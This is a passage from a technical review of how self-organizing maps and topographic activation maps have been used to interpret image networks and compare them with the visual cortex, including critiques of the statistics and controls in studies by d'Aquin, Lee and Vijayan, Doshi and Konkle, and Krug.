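The result for the museum classes mostly holds up. Assuming natural logarithms, the top score of 0.52 is more than ten times the score expected for a random group of 2,416, while the bottom score of 0.039 is about the chance level. If the reference map contains only the balanced set of 4,832 painters, the chance level falls to about 0.02, because the group then makes up half of the reference. The fully connected layer does separate the two classes, but the embedding layer, once averaged over words, shows little or no separation between them.

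The rankings of smaller groups are less reliable. D'Aquin ranked artistic movements with more than 20 painters in the data, then DBpedia categories with at least 30. Abstract impressionism ranked high in the last layer, which could mean it overlaps with one of the target classes. Abstract art scored high in the earlier layers and fairly low in the last, perhaps because people describe abstract artists in unusual words that have little to do with museums. Among the categories, painters from Florence stood out in the last layer, and painters from Antwerp and New York City in the embedding layer.

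D'Aquin also noticed that many of the top categories concerned places or personal attributes, such as "American Women Painters" and "Jewish Painters", and fewer concerned the artists' work, such as "Landscape Artists". D'Aquin suggests that a weak network relies on crude and possibly biased predictors.

That could be right, but a ranking of groups of different sizes may largely reflect their size, because small groups can score higher by chance. A random group of 30 painters can be expected to score up to 2.1, four times the best score of the museum classes, while a random group of 151 scores around 0.8 at most. Painters from one city are probably a smaller group than landscape artists, and would then rank higher even if the network had learned nothing about cities.

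Comparing the same group across layers is much safer than comparing different groups, because the group's size does not change. The change in abstract art's score from the early layer to the late one is therefore better evidence than its rank in either. But the chance level can still differ somewhat between layers if one layer's map uses its units more evenly than another's, so each layer needs its own random groups to estimate it.

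### Gender and ethnicity in a network that estimates age

For a larger test, d'Aquin added a fully connected layer to ResNet18, a convolutional image network, and trained the resulting network to estimate people's ages from photographs in the UTKFace collection. Its estimates were off by 6.44 years on average and accounted for 80% of the variation in age. Each photograph also has gender and ethnicity labels, which the training did not use.

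D'Aquin first divided the ages into young, medium and old, and found that relative entropy again broadly rose towards the output for these groups. Both genders scored low in the second of ResNet18's four stages. The gender coded 1 scored slightly higher than the other in general and clearly higher in the last layer. The ethnic group coded 2 stood out in the last layer, and those coded 1 and 4 stood out in the first stage, perhaps because they are easier to distinguish visually. Ethnicities scored higher than genders on average across the layers, which d'Aquin read as a sign that ethnicity matters more than gender in the model's age estimates.

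The comparison between gender and ethnicity has a flaw that no amount of data would fix. A group that makes up a share w of the reference data can never score more than ln(1/w), because every unit's overall share q is at least w times the group's share p. For half of the photographs the ceiling is ln 2 = 0.69, and for a fifth it is ln 5 = 1.61. So if a layer separated two equal genders perfectly, and also five equal ethnic groups perfectly, ethnicity would still score more than twice as high. (The same ceiling flatters the painter network. If the reference is the balanced set, its 0.52 is three quarters of the maximum.)

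D'Aquin also cautions that the ethnic groups in the collection may differ in age. If they do, a layer that represented only age would give them different hit maps. Comparing a group's hit map with those of random groups of the same size and ages would separate the effect of ethnicity from those of age and group size. Hit maps alone can't show whether the network uses a concept that its layers represent.

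### Classes gather in the later stages

A more systematic study by Lee and Vijayan (2023), *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models* (first released in 2022, last revised in 2024), looked only at the classes that image networks learn to recognise. Lee and Vijayan examined ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG19 and DenseNet121, four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted one map at each of four depths, which in the ResNets are the ends of the four main stages.

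They reduced each filter's responses to four numbers: the maximum, the mean, the standard deviation and the centre of mass, which records roughly where in the image the filter responded. In ResNet18 this gives 256 numbers per image in the first stage and 2,048 in the last. The maps used cosine distance and had 20 by 20 units with opposite edges joined. Maps of 100, 900 and 1,600 units gave similar results.

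Lee and Vijayan trained the maps on 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set, 50 from each class, and tested them on another 50,000 from its validation set. Using the validation set was a good precaution because a network may group the images it was trained on more neatly than new ones.

The toroidal map has 400 units for 1,000 classes, so classes have to share units. To measure how tightly each class clusters on the map, Lee and Vijayan located the class's centre and calculated how far its images' ten closest units lay from that centre, using the shortest path around the torus.

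In each network, the images of a class lay much closer together in the later stages than in the earlier ones. The validation images showed the same trend, though more classes were exceptions. The trend also appeared in copies of ResNet50 trained on three other image collections. In the two ResNets, images that the network misclassified lay farther on average from the centre of their correct class than images it classified correctly.

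We would expect the classes to gather in the last stage, since it feeds almost directly into the network's answer, and a misclassified image should lie nearer some other class. The finding is still a useful check on the maps, because they recovered, without labels, an arrangement the network needs in order to work. The gradual tightening of the classes through the middle stages is less expected.

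### Are the early codes really all alike?

Lee and Vijayan also propose the functional telescope hypothesis, in which early layers squeeze all images into nearly identical codes and later layers spread them out again, a little like the two lenses of a telescope. As evidence, they report that the codebook vectors of the first-stage map are very close to one another in cosine distance, while those of the last-stage map are much farther apart. The centres of 100 randomly chosen classes show the same pattern. A few principal components also capture more of the variation in the first stage than in later ones.

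The cosine distances are weak evidence because these vectors probably share a large mean, which would shrink all the distances. Activations at the end of a ResNet stage are never negative, so their maxima, means and standard deviations can't cancel out when averaged across vectors. Lee and Vijayan don't mention subtracting the mean.

The centre of mass could produce the trend on its own. At the usual image size, ResNet's first stage has 56 by 56 positions and its last has 7 by 7, so a response spread evenly over the image has its centre about 28 positions from the edge in the first stage and about 3 in the last. Suppose these positions go into the vectors unscaled, and that for each filter the other numbers contribute a squared length of 4 that is completely different from image to image. The cosine distance between two images is then 4/(784 + 4) = 0.005 in the first stage and 4/(9 + 4) =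 0.31 in the last, about sixty times larger, even though the images differ by the same amount in both stages. If Lee and Vijayan rescaled the positions, this problem goes away, but the shared part of the other three numbers remains.

The principal components are better evidence, since the standard calculation subtracts the average first. But the comparison uses the top 30 components in every stage, which for ResNet18 is 12% of the available dimensions in the first stage and 1.5% in the last. Even data that varied equally in every direction would therefore seem more compressed in the early stages.

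The class results depend less on this, since a shared mean doesn't by itself ruin a map. Unscaled positions could still scatter a class by making the first-stage map sort photographs partly by where the subject is in the frame.

Lee and Vijayan also report no baseline map from an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from training. Such a baseline can matter a great deal, as *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) shows in a search for hidden states in transformers trained on artificial sequences, where the true states are known. In the easy cases, an untrained transformer with the same design showed nearly the same pattern of transitions between states as the trained one.

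Comparison with an untrained network might support one half of the telescope hypothesis. If two perpendicular inputs pass through a wide, fully connected layer that has random weights centred on zero and, like ResNets, sets negative outputs to zero, the resulting codes have a cosine similarity of about 1/π, or 0.32. The similarity rises to 0.49 after a second such layer and 0.60 after a third. Codes in this simple random network grow more alike with depth, so if a trained network's codes grow more different, training is probably the cause. The similarity of the early codes, however, may not require training. Convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers could behave differently, and running untrained versions of the four networks would test this with little effort.

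### Images altered to fool the network

Lee and Vijayan also use the hypothesis to explain adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. They argue that if early codes are nearly identical, a small change should be enough to turn one into another. In an early version of the study, they altered 100 images to make the networks classify them as "toaster". In the later version, they used 500 images and accepted any wrong classification.

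The adversarial changes altered no pixel by more than 1/255 of the full brightness range, but they reduced accuracy on the 500 images from 77.8% to 3.6% for ResNet18 and from 93.0% to 6.6% for ResNet50. Random noise of the same maximum size did not change either accuracy. Lee and Vijayan then compared where the original and altered images landed on the maps. The adversarial images hardly moved in the first stage but moved noticeably farther in the last. Images with random noise hardly moved in any of the four stages.

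The random noise makes this experiment convincing because it rules out the possibility that any disturbance grows as it passes through the network. The growth must depend on the particular direction of the change, which was chosen for the attack because it affects the output.

The small movements on the first-stage map mean that the attack's early effect is small compared with the ordinary differences between photographs. They don't show that the early codes are alike, because a SOM adapts to the scale of its data and spreads its units over the cloud of points whatever its size. If all images sat in a tiny cloud and the attack moved them a long way within it, the map would show large jumps. The small movements fit any network in which later layers amplify certain small changes, with or without compressed early codes.

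### Have maps reached transformers?

Lee and Vijayan expected their results to hold for modern convolutional networks but left open whether the hypothesis applies to transformers, which work differently. Studies using self-organizing maps have done little to settle this. Luo and Yuan say little work combines SOMs with vision transformers, and their own ViT-SOM trains the map and the network together, so it can't show how an ordinary transformer arranges its classes. For language models, *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) used SOMs on internal activations and found that refusing a request corresponds to several closely related directions rather than one. Nobody seems to have repeated d'Aquin's concept scores or Lee and Vijayan's class measurements on a transformer.

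At least one method other than self-organizing maps has produced a similar result. *HOLE* (2025) describes a method that links points at increasing distances and records which groups form and merge. Applied to 200 small photographs in ten classes, it found no class clusters at layer 9 of a vision transformer and several clear ones at layer 11. This resembles the late clustering of classes in convolutional networks, but 20 photographs per class is a small sample, and two layers are too few to show how gradual the change is.

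*Cluster Paths* (2025) covers far more data and uses no grid. It records the activity of a vision transformer for 150,000 ImageNet images at three depths and at the output, and runs k-means at each. Each image then has a path, such as clusters 13, 5 and 7 followed by one of 100 clusters at the output, and people can look at the photographs that share a path to see what they have in common. d'Aquin's scores also ignore the grid, so anyone could apply them directly to these clusters. With 20 clusters at each depth instead of 225 units, the chance level for a group of 151 would drop from about 0.8 to 0.06.

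## What have maps of image embeddings shown about how objects are organised?

D'Aquin's scores and Lee and Vijayan's distances describe one group of inputs at a time. A map's layout can also show how groups lie relative to each other, for example whether all animals share a region, or whether faces sit next to bodies. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* (Doshi and Konkle, 2023) studied this layout in AlexNet, a 2012 image network, and compared it with the human visual cortex.

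### Why compare a map with the brain?

Part of the human visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, has a fairly regular layout. One broad zone responds more strongly to pictures of animals, and the zone beside it responds more to inanimate objects. Similarly, some zones respond more to things that are big in real life, such as tables, and others to small things, such as mugs, even when the pictures are the same size. Small regions within these zones respond especially strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words.

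Some neuroscientists regard the small regions as separate modules, each with its own specialised origin. Others think the cortex lays out a single general space of visual features, with faces in one part of it. AlexNet can help test whether the second idea could work, because it learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes without any mechanism specific to faces. If a smooth map of its activity has a face cluster, general visual features are enough to produce one. That wouldn't prove the brain's face region arises in the same way, and Doshi and Konkle don't present the SOM as a model of how the cortex develops.

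Doshi and Konkle used the 4,096 neurons of AlexNet's penultimate layer and the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The map had 20 by 20 units, or 125 photographs per unit, well above Kohonen's rough guideline of 50. The units started on the plane of the first two principal components, which were computed from a sample of 400 photographs to save time. Training consisted of 100 passes through all the photographs, while the neighbourhood radius shrank from 10 to almost zero.

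To test the finished map, they showed AlexNet new pictures and calculated each map unit's response as the dot product of the unit's codebook vector and the picture's activation vector. They coloured each unit by the group of pictures that produced the higher average response, with a deeper colour for a bigger difference.

### Animals, objects, faces and scenes

With 120 pictures of animals and 120 of objects, the map divided into a broad animal zone and a broad object zone. Grouping the same pictures by real-life size instead gave a broad zone for big things and another for small things. The two divisions ran roughly at right angles to each other.

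Both divisions persisted when the objects were unrecognisable. Doshi and Konkle also used "texforms", pictures that keep an object's local texture and coarse shape but are too distorted for people to recognise. The 400 units' preferences for texforms correlated with their preferences for the original pictures at r = 0.93 for animals versus objects and r = 0.85 for big versus small. So the "animal zone" may be a zone for the textures and rough shapes that animals tend to have. The human cortex also keeps its broad zones when people look at texforms.

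Doshi and Konkle tested for selectivity to faces and scenes using 240 greyscale pictures in eight categories, including faces, bodies, cats, cars and buildings. They measured selectivity by d′, the difference between a unit's average response to one category and its average response to all the others, divided by the typical spread of its responses. Face-selective units clustered in one part of the map and building-selective units in another. The most face-selective unit responded more to each of the 30 faces than to any of the other 210 pictures. Because the best of 400 units could score highly partly by chance, they tested the same unit on a separate set of 400 colour pictures. It again responded most strongly to faces on average, and the most building-selective unit responded most strongly to scenes.

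In the brain, the face region lies within the animal zone and the scene region within the object zone. To check whether the map has the same arrangement, Doshi and Konkle calculated the probability that a random unit from the animal zone is more face-selective than a random unit from the object zone. This probability, the area under a curve (AUC), would be 0.5 if there were no relationship. It was 0.88 with the grey pictures and 0.73 with the colour ones. The equivalent AUCs for scenes and the object zone were 0.75 and 0.65.

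### What happens when the ingredients change

Doshi and Konkle also made maps with different networks, inputs and settings, including the untrained network that is missing from Lee and Vijayan's study:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| AlexNet before training | No broad zones |
| Random codebook vectors | No broad zones |
| Raw pixels instead of activations | No broad zones |
| Other or larger samples of photographs for the starting plane | Little or no change |
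| Two to three times as many map units | Same zones and clusters |
| AlexNet trained on Ecoset, a collection with fewer animal categories | Similar zones, still no body region |
| AlexNet trained without class labels | Similar zones, but less clear-cut |

The first three rows make this the most carefully controlled map study of image networks. They show that neither the SOM algorithm, the design of AlexNet nor the colours in the pictures produce the broad zones on their own. The last row matters for the argument about the brain because it shows that the network doesn't need labels identifying which photographs show animals.

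### Drawing a picture for each map unit

A codebook vector of 4,096 numbers is hard to interpret, so Doshi and Konkle used gradient ascent to generate a picture for each map unit. They treated the SOM as one more layer on top of AlexNet, with the codebook vectors as its weights. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the chosen unit's response, then adjusted all the pixels slightly to increase that response.

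The resulting pictures are rich in texture and change gradually across the map, from animal-like patterns in one part to scene-like ones in another. The gradual change is expected, since neighbouring units have similar codebook vectors, but the pictures also suggest which visual features vary across the grid, without anyone having to choose categories in advance.

Images made by gradient ascent can exaggerate what a unit represents, because the method maximises the dot product between the image's activation vector and the unit's codebook vector. This dot product keeps growing as the activations get stronger, even after they have passed the codebook vector. An image whose activation vector is as close as possible to the codebook vector would better show what the unit represents. Doshi and Konkle also show the real photograph that activates each unit most strongly.

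### Where the map and the brain differ

The cortex has three broad zones, for big objects, small objects and animals of any size. The map has four, because it also separates big animals from small ones.

A fourth zone could have been an artifact of flattening 4,096 dimensions onto a grid. To check, Doshi and Konkle correlated the activations of all 4,096 neurons for every pair of the 240 pictures. They found the four-way split there too, so they attribute it to AlexNet rather than the SOM. Anyone can check a map finding this way. However, they displayed the correlations with multidimensional scaling, which also flattens the data. Averaging the correlations within and between the four groups would avoid flattening.

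The map also has a cluster selective for cars and one somewhat selective for cats. Neuroscientists have found no brain region that is highly selective for cars. The car cluster might arise because ImageNet's classes include many vehicles and very few people.

The map has no clear body region when bodies are compared with all the other categories, but when Doshi and Konkle left faces out of the comparison, body selectivity appeared in exactly the units that were selective for faces. Suppose, for example, that a unit's average response is 10 to faces, 7 to bodies and 3 to each of the other six categories, with a standard deviation of 1 within every category. The seven categories other than bodies average 4, with a large spread because of the strong responses to faces, so d′ for bodies is only 1.5. Without faces, the average falls to 3 and the spread shrinks, so d′ rises to 4. The network therefore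 does respond distinctively to bodies, but in nearly the same place on the map as faces.

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* supports this reading without using a map. It describes an AlexNet trained on ImageNet without class labels, in which some neurons are selective for bodies and others for faces, scenes or written words.

### Why shuffling the units is a weak test

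Doshi and Konkle tested whether the face-selective units fell in the animal zone more often than expected by chance. They randomly shuffled the selectivity scores among the 400 units 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled AUC exceeded the real one. They report p-values below 0.00001 for faces, but 1,000 shuffles can't establish a p-value much below 0.001, even if no shuffled AUC exceeds the real one.

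A more basic problem is that neighbouring units will have similar preferences for any two groups of pictures, even random ones. Responses are dot products, so a unit's preference for animals over objects equals the dot product of its codebook vector with a fixed vector, the average animal minus the average object. Neighbouring units have similar codebook vectors, so their preferences vary smoothly across the map. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so the test compares a smooth map with 1,000 speckled ones. A fair test would compare it with other smooth maps.

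How unlikely a result is by chance can depend heavily on whether the map's units are independent. If the animal and object zones each had 200 independent units, chance would give an AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the map instead consisted of 16 independent blocks of 25 nearly identical units, with eight blocks in each zone, the standard deviation would be 0.15. The AUC of 0.65 for scenes in the colour pictures would be five standard deviations above chance in the first case but only one in the second, where chance would produce a value at least that high about one time in six. The 0.88 for faces would still be rare in the second case, at roughly one time in 200. Nobody knows how many independent blocks the real map has, so these figures only illustrate how much the probabilities could change. The texform correlations look safer, since even with 16 independent blocks a correlation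 of 0.85 would be very unlikely by chance.

Brain researchers face the same problem, because neighbouring points on the cortex are alike too. They often use the spin test, which projects a brain map onto a sphere, rotates it at random and projects it back, so that the map stays smooth but loses its alignment with other maps. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, tested it on pairs of unrelated smooth maps. The test wrongly found a relationship in the expected 5% of pairs when the maps were made on a sphere, but in more when they were made on the folded surface of the brain. This error rate rose with the smoothness of the maps. Both effects occurred because the projection distorts distances. In these simulations, discarding the 77.5% of rotations that distorted distances most brought the error rate back to about 5%.

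A SOM on a torus makes this easier, because one map can slide over the other and wrap around without changing any distances. A 20 by 20 torus has 399 such shifts. Sliding wouldn't work on Doshi and Konkle's map, which has edges, but they could compare the AUC for faces with the AUCs for random groups of 30 pictures. The units would stay in place, so every random group's selectivity map would be as smooth as the face map. Random groups of painters would test d'Aquin's French painters in much the same way.

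### Distance in training, dot product in testing

Doshi and Konkle matched photographs to units by Euclidean distance during training, but measured the trained units' responses by dot product. The closest unit to a picture may not be the one that responds most strongly. Suppose one unit has the codebook vector (6, 2), another has (2, 3), and a picture's activation vector is also (2, 3). The picture is at distance 0 from the second unit, whose response is 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. The first unit is 4.1 away, but its response is 6 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 18, because its codebook vector is longer.

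If the same two points, (6, 2) and (2, 3), are the average animal and the average object, a unit lying exactly on the average object still scores higher for animals (18) than for objects (13). The border between the two zones therefore depends partly on which group of pictures produces stronger activity overall.

The face and scene clusters are less affected by this problem because they are measured with d′. Doubling the length of a codebook vector doubles both the difference between a unit's average responses and their spread, so d′ stays the same. The depth of colour in the maps of animals and objects can change with vector length, which somewhat weakens the comparison with the untrained network. Smaller activations would make that network's preferences look fainter even if they were equally consistent. Using d′ for both networks would settle the matter, and rescaling all the vectors to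 equal length would also remove the mismatch.

### Why other groups found body regions

Two earlier studies of AlexNet did report body regions, though they used different layers, methods and definitions of a region.

In *Principles governing the topological organization of object selectivities in ventral temporal cortex*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reduced the 1,000 numbers in AlexNet's output layer to four principal components, which kept 47% of the variance. They fitted a map of 200 by 200 units to the same 50,000 photographs, with all vectors rescaled to length 1, and measured responses by closeness instead of dot product. A unit counted as selective for body parts if its responses to them exceeded those to faces, places and tools by at least half a standard deviation and the difference was statistically significant. This is a fairly low threshold, because with bell-shaped responses,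 a unit that just passes responds more strongly to a random body picture than to a random other picture only 64% of the time.

The map had two regions for bodies and two for faces, as the human cortex does. To compare the layouts, Zhang and colleagues warped the map onto the cortex, chose the rotation that best aligned the face regions, and judged by eye how well the other regions matched. The match for faces is partly a result of choosing that rotation, so the evidence that the layouts are similar comes from the other three categories.

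The number of regions also depends on the neighbourhood radius, which Zhang and colleagues kept constant during training at a value based on the reach of neurons in the human temporal lobe. They coloured each unit by the direction of its codebook vector in the plane of the first two components. At the smallest radius, the colours were scattered. At moderate values, the full range of colours recurred in many small pinwheels, and at the largest, a single pinwheel filled the map. They conclude that the reach of neurons shapes the layout of the cortex. Two face regions on a map instead of one may therefore reflect the radius more than the network. Doshi and Konkle started with a radius of half the grid, which favours a single region per category.

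The same study found a correlation of 0.63 between the map and recordings from 482 neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The correlation measures whether pairs of objects that produce similar responses in the map also do so in the neurons, so shuffling the map's units wouldn't change it. It supports AlexNet as a model of what the monkey's neurons respond to, but it isn't evidence for the map's layout.

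In *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, Keller, Gao and Welling (2021) trained a different kind of map, a toroidal grid of 64 by 64 units, to compress and reconstruct the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, assuming that nearby units vary together. Clusters selective for faces, bodies and places appeared, with similar sizes and relative positions across four random starts. The body pictures showed headless bodies and hands, so faces in the pictures can't explain the result, though the body cluster still overlapped with the face cluster.

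That overlap fits Doshi and Konkle's later analysis quite well. AlexNet seems to represent faces and bodies in neighbouring parts of its feature space, so whether a map has a "body region" depends on the layer, the comparison pictures and the threshold. In the human brain, the face and body regions are also close together but easier to tell apart.

### Comparisons with the cortex since 2025

Later work has examined what such maps might explain about the cortex, rather than whether they resemble it. In *Structured interconnectivity optimizes neural geometry for balancing specificity and generalization*, Zhang, Liu and Liu (2025) took a SOM of AlexNet's object space, with its clusters for faces, bodies, tools and places, and added connections between the units. They made the probability of a connection fall exponentially with distance on the grid and varied how quickly it fell.

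They compared this model with recordings from 307 neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex. In the area whose neurons probably have more connections, responses to objects varied along fewer effective dimensions (24, compared with 32 in the other area), separated categories less sharply, and generalised better across different views of an object. In the model, basing the reach of connections on real wiring lengths gave a good balance between telling objects apart and generalising. The model assumes a map from the start, so this result isn't further evidence that the cortex is organised like a SOM.

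Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, fitted maps of 25 by 25 units to networks for vision, touch, hearing, smell and memory. They wanted to explain why mammals with a relatively large neocortex tend to have a relatively small olfactory system. They gave the vision network (a ResNet18) small patches at different places in the image, rather than whole photographs, and recorded which place each map unit responded to most. The maps therefore show how the networks organise positions in the input, not kinds of objects.

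Imam and colleagues scored each map by how close together the preferred places of neighbouring units were, where 0 means no closer than in a random arrangement and 1 means perfect order. The maps for vision, touch and hearing scored 0.90, 0.86 and 0.89, while the map for smell scored 0.11. The memory network's map was also disordered. The pattern held across ten random seeds and a range of SOM settings. They chose the winning unit by a weighted sum in both training and testing, so their maps avoid the mismatch in Doshi and Konkle's.

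The low score for smell is partly due to the data. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but the simulated smell receptors are listed in an arbitrary order, so the map has no spatial order to recover. The vision network also has local connections built in. Imam and colleagues addressed this by training fully connected networks from scratch, and these still developed local connections for vision, touch and hearing but not for smell. This is stronger evidence than the maps alone that the structure of the input matters.

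Other recent comparisons use networks trained with spatial constraints, like Lu and colleagues' All-TNN, instead of fitting a map afterwards. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) used one to predict previously unknown selective networks in the brain, including one for animals, and then found matching activity in brain scans of people watching videos. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) found, in scans of 18 people, that the regions for hands and tools overlapped on the left side of the visual cortex, presumably because people act with both. Five versions of a spatially constrained network separated body parts from objects, as the underside of the brain does, but none had this overlap.

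## Can a network's neurons be laid out as a map?

Most networks have no sheet of neurons like All-TNN's. The numbering of neurons in an ordinary fully connected layer is arbitrary, so a picture of their activity in that order looks like static. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) wanted something closer to the coloured scalp maps that doctors make from EEG recordings of brain activity. They placed each neuron in a layer of a trained network on a flat disc, close to neurons with similar responses. In the earlier table of four photographs, this means mapping the columns instead of the rows.

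### From activations to a scalp map

The method starts with groups of inputs, such as pictures of the ten digits. For each neuron, Krug and colleagues compute the average activation for each group and subtract the average over all groups. Like centring, this removes any activity that the groups share. For example, if a neuron averages 6 for zeros, 2 for ones and 1 for twos, and the three groups are of equal size, its overall average is 3 and its profile is (3, −1, −2).

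The next step is to lay out the neurons so that those with similar profiles are close together. Krug and colleagues tried a SOM, a graph linking the most similar pairs of neurons, the projections PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and a method that treats neurons as particles that attract or repel each other.

A spacing step can then spread the neurons evenly over a disc. It runs for 1,000 rounds and uses only the neurons' positions, not their profiles. Under the published formulas, neurons less than about 24 units apart repel each other, and more distant ones attract each other weakly. The particle method already has such forces built in, so the step is added only to the other five methods, which gives 11 layouts.

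Finally, the program colours the neurons, making one picture per group. Red means a neuron is more active for the group than on average, blue means less active, and white means no difference. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, and the program fills the space between neurons by blending their colours. A disc as wide as the picture covers about 7,850 pixels, so with 128 neurons more than 98% of the coloured area is interpolated.

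Interpolation can make a map misleading when the layout has gaps. In the t-SNE layout, a cluster of highly active neurons was surrounded by empty space, and interpolation spread their red into it, so most neurons wrongly appeared highly active. The spacing step prevents this by closing the gaps, but doing so also removes information about which neurons were unalike. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, concludes that the finished maps can't be used to judge how similar two neurons are, only to compare groups.

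### Why the self-organizing map split its regions

Krug and colleagues tested the layouts on a small network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The SOM had 12 by 12 units, enough for each neuron to have its own unit. They first coloured all 11 layouts for the digit 0 and compared them by eye. Every layout formed patches of similar colour, but only the SOM split neurons that were active together into several separate regions.

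Training a SOM makes neighbouring units similar, but Krug and colleagues explain that there is no penalty for placing similar neurons far apart. For example, a row of five units could have the codebook values 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0.1. The row looks smooth because no two neighbours differ by more than 1, yet a neuron with the value 0 is placed at one end and a neuron with the value 0.1 at the other.

Whether training repairs such a fold depends on the neighbourhood radius. When an input of 0 arrives, the first unit is the BMU and the last unit is four places away. At radius 1, the neighbourhood function at the last unit is exp(−8) = 0.0003, so the two ends have almost no influence on each other. At radius 3, it is 0.41. So a wide neighbourhood early in training can often straighten a fold that a narrow one would leave in place.

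Krug and colleagues used MiniSom's default settings, which include a radius of one grid step. Kohonen's advice would have given a starting radius of about 6. The settings may therefore have caused some of the splitting. A better-trained SOM might have split fewer groups, but it could still have split some because the rule has no term that prevents splitting.

Two separate regions on a SOM don't prove that there are two kinds of neuron. Comparing the codebook vectors of the two regions would show whether the regions differ.

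### What the quality scores measure

Krug and colleagues preferred the six layouts with a spacing step, partly because these are round like a scalp map. They made each one 100 times from the same input, along with a baseline that spaced out randomly placed neurons. They left the plain SOM out of this comparison, so the evidence against it is visual.

They scored the pictures in two ways. First, they blurred each picture, or shrank and re-enlarged it, and measured how much it changed; less change was better. Second, they counted the separate red and blue regions and measured their average size; fewer, larger regions were better.

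UMAP with spacing performed best overall. In the digit network, t-SNE with spacing scored about as well on blurring and shrinking but produced more and smaller regions. The SOM with spacing was in the middle, and the particle method from a random start did about as badly as the baseline. In a convolutional network, where each point on the map is a filter, UMAP with spacing ranked first on every score.

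None of these scores uses the original activations, so a layout that put unrelated neurons side by side could still score well if their colours formed large smooth patches. The ranking therefore doesn't show that UMAP preserves distances between neurons better than a SOM does.

In Krug's thesis, when each filter was coloured by its maximum activation, large red areas covered the maps and even the random baseline often scored highly. In another test, the digits were in different positions in the image, which blurred the group averages. These maps scored higher than those made from centred digits, and Krug suspects they looked better because they had less information to show. The scores also varied surprisingly between repeats, even for PCA, which gives the same starting layout every time. Krug attributes much of this variation to the spacing step.

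Some of the smoothness comes from the method, as on a SOM of photographs, so even neurons with random profiles would form patches. The differences between groups are more informative than the patches.

### The groups decide what can appear

A neuron's profile shows only how its average activation differs between the chosen groups. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 for slanted digits and 0 for upright ones, and half of the pictures of every digit are slanted. Its average is 4 for each digit, so its profile is all zeros and it is white on all ten maps. Grouping the same pictures by slant would make it one of the most strongly coloured neurons.

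Krug and colleagues found a white region in every map of a network that classifies clothing, and took it to mean that the network wasn't using its full capacity. Krug, Olson and Stober found a similar region in maps of faces in *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps*. They suggest that it may contain filters sensitive to things that don't occur in pictures of faces. A similar explanation could well apply to the clothing network.

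With only two groups of equal size, the maps are always exact opposites. If a neuron averages 5 for women and 3 for men, the overall average is 4, so the maps show +1 for women and −1 for men. The method produces this contrast for every neuron in every network, so only the strength of the contrast is informative.

The layout also depends on the groups used to compute it. In one experiment, Krug computed the layout from groups that combined each digit with the network's confidence in its answer. When Krug coloured that layout for the ten digits alone, the 8 had no clear region, partly because the layout had been optimised for the digit-and-confidence groups.

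### Mislabelled clothes, faces and a network in training

Krug and colleagues first used their maps to look for label errors that they had planted. In a set of clothing pictures, they relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in the test data as trousers. They then made separate maps for the correctly and wrongly classified pictures with each label. The map for wrongly classified "trousers" closely resembled the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which revealed the error.

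In a second test, they relabelled 90% of the zeros in the training data as ones. The correctly and wrongly classified zeros had nearly the same map, since the network still responded to both as zeros. However, sneakers and ankle boots produced a similar pattern with no planted error, because the network had trouble telling them apart. A map like this can suggest where to look, but someone still has to check the pictures. An ordinary table of labels against predictions would also have exposed errors this large.

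Second, Krug and colleagues searched for racial bias in VGG16, a convolutional network that developers often reuse as the first part of other systems. They gave it photographs from FairFace, a collection labelled by race, age and gender, and made maps for seven racial categories and seven random groups. In the second pooling layer, the racial categories were clearly easier to tell apart than the random groups, except that the Latino-Hispanic map looked as if it could have come from a random group. The Black and Indian maps looked especially similar.

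The random groups, which d'Aquin's study of gender and ethnicity lacked, make it unlikely that the differences between categories are only noise. But the groups can't show whether the network responds to faces or to something else that differs between the categories, such as lighting or background. Krug and colleagues also stress that a system built on VGG16 isn't necessarily biased, and recommend using the maps to decide which biases to test for.

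Reading such maps by eye is not very reliable either. For the same layer, Krug, Olson and Stober report that every racial category, including Latino-Hispanic, has its own pattern. In the fifth pooling layer, they found that the Black and Indian maps were highly similar but saw no clear pattern for the White and Middle Eastern categories.

*Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) extended the work to VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and to all 126 combinations of race, age and gender. Age made the largest difference in the maps of all three networks, especially for the youngest and oldest people. Race made less difference, and gender mattered mostly for people aged 10 to 59.

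Group size may exaggerate the result for the oldest people, as it could for d'Aquin's smaller groups of painters. The collection has 842 photographs of people over 70, or about 60 for each of the 14 combinations, whereas the larger groups have 640 each. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about 3.3 times as large for a group of 60. This larger error adds colour to the maps of the oldest people even if the network responds to them as it does to everyone else.

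Krug and Stober also trained linear classifiers to recognise the 126 groups from the activations. In the middle layers, these did well on the faces used for training but poorly on new ones. The good training results mean little, because a linear classifier can fit almost any labels when it has many more numbers per face than there are training faces. A layer with 512 filters can supply up to 32,768 numbers per face, and there were at most about 14,500 training faces. Krug and Stober argue that a more complex classifier would probably generalise, but they didn't test one.

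Third, Krug and colleagues used the maps to follow a digit network through training. They saved the network after each of the 1,875 batches in one pass through the data, and used the layout from the last saved state to draw the maps for all of them. Shapes began to appear after about 20 batches, and little changed after about 500. The maps for the digits 1 and 4 settled earlier than those for 0 and 6.

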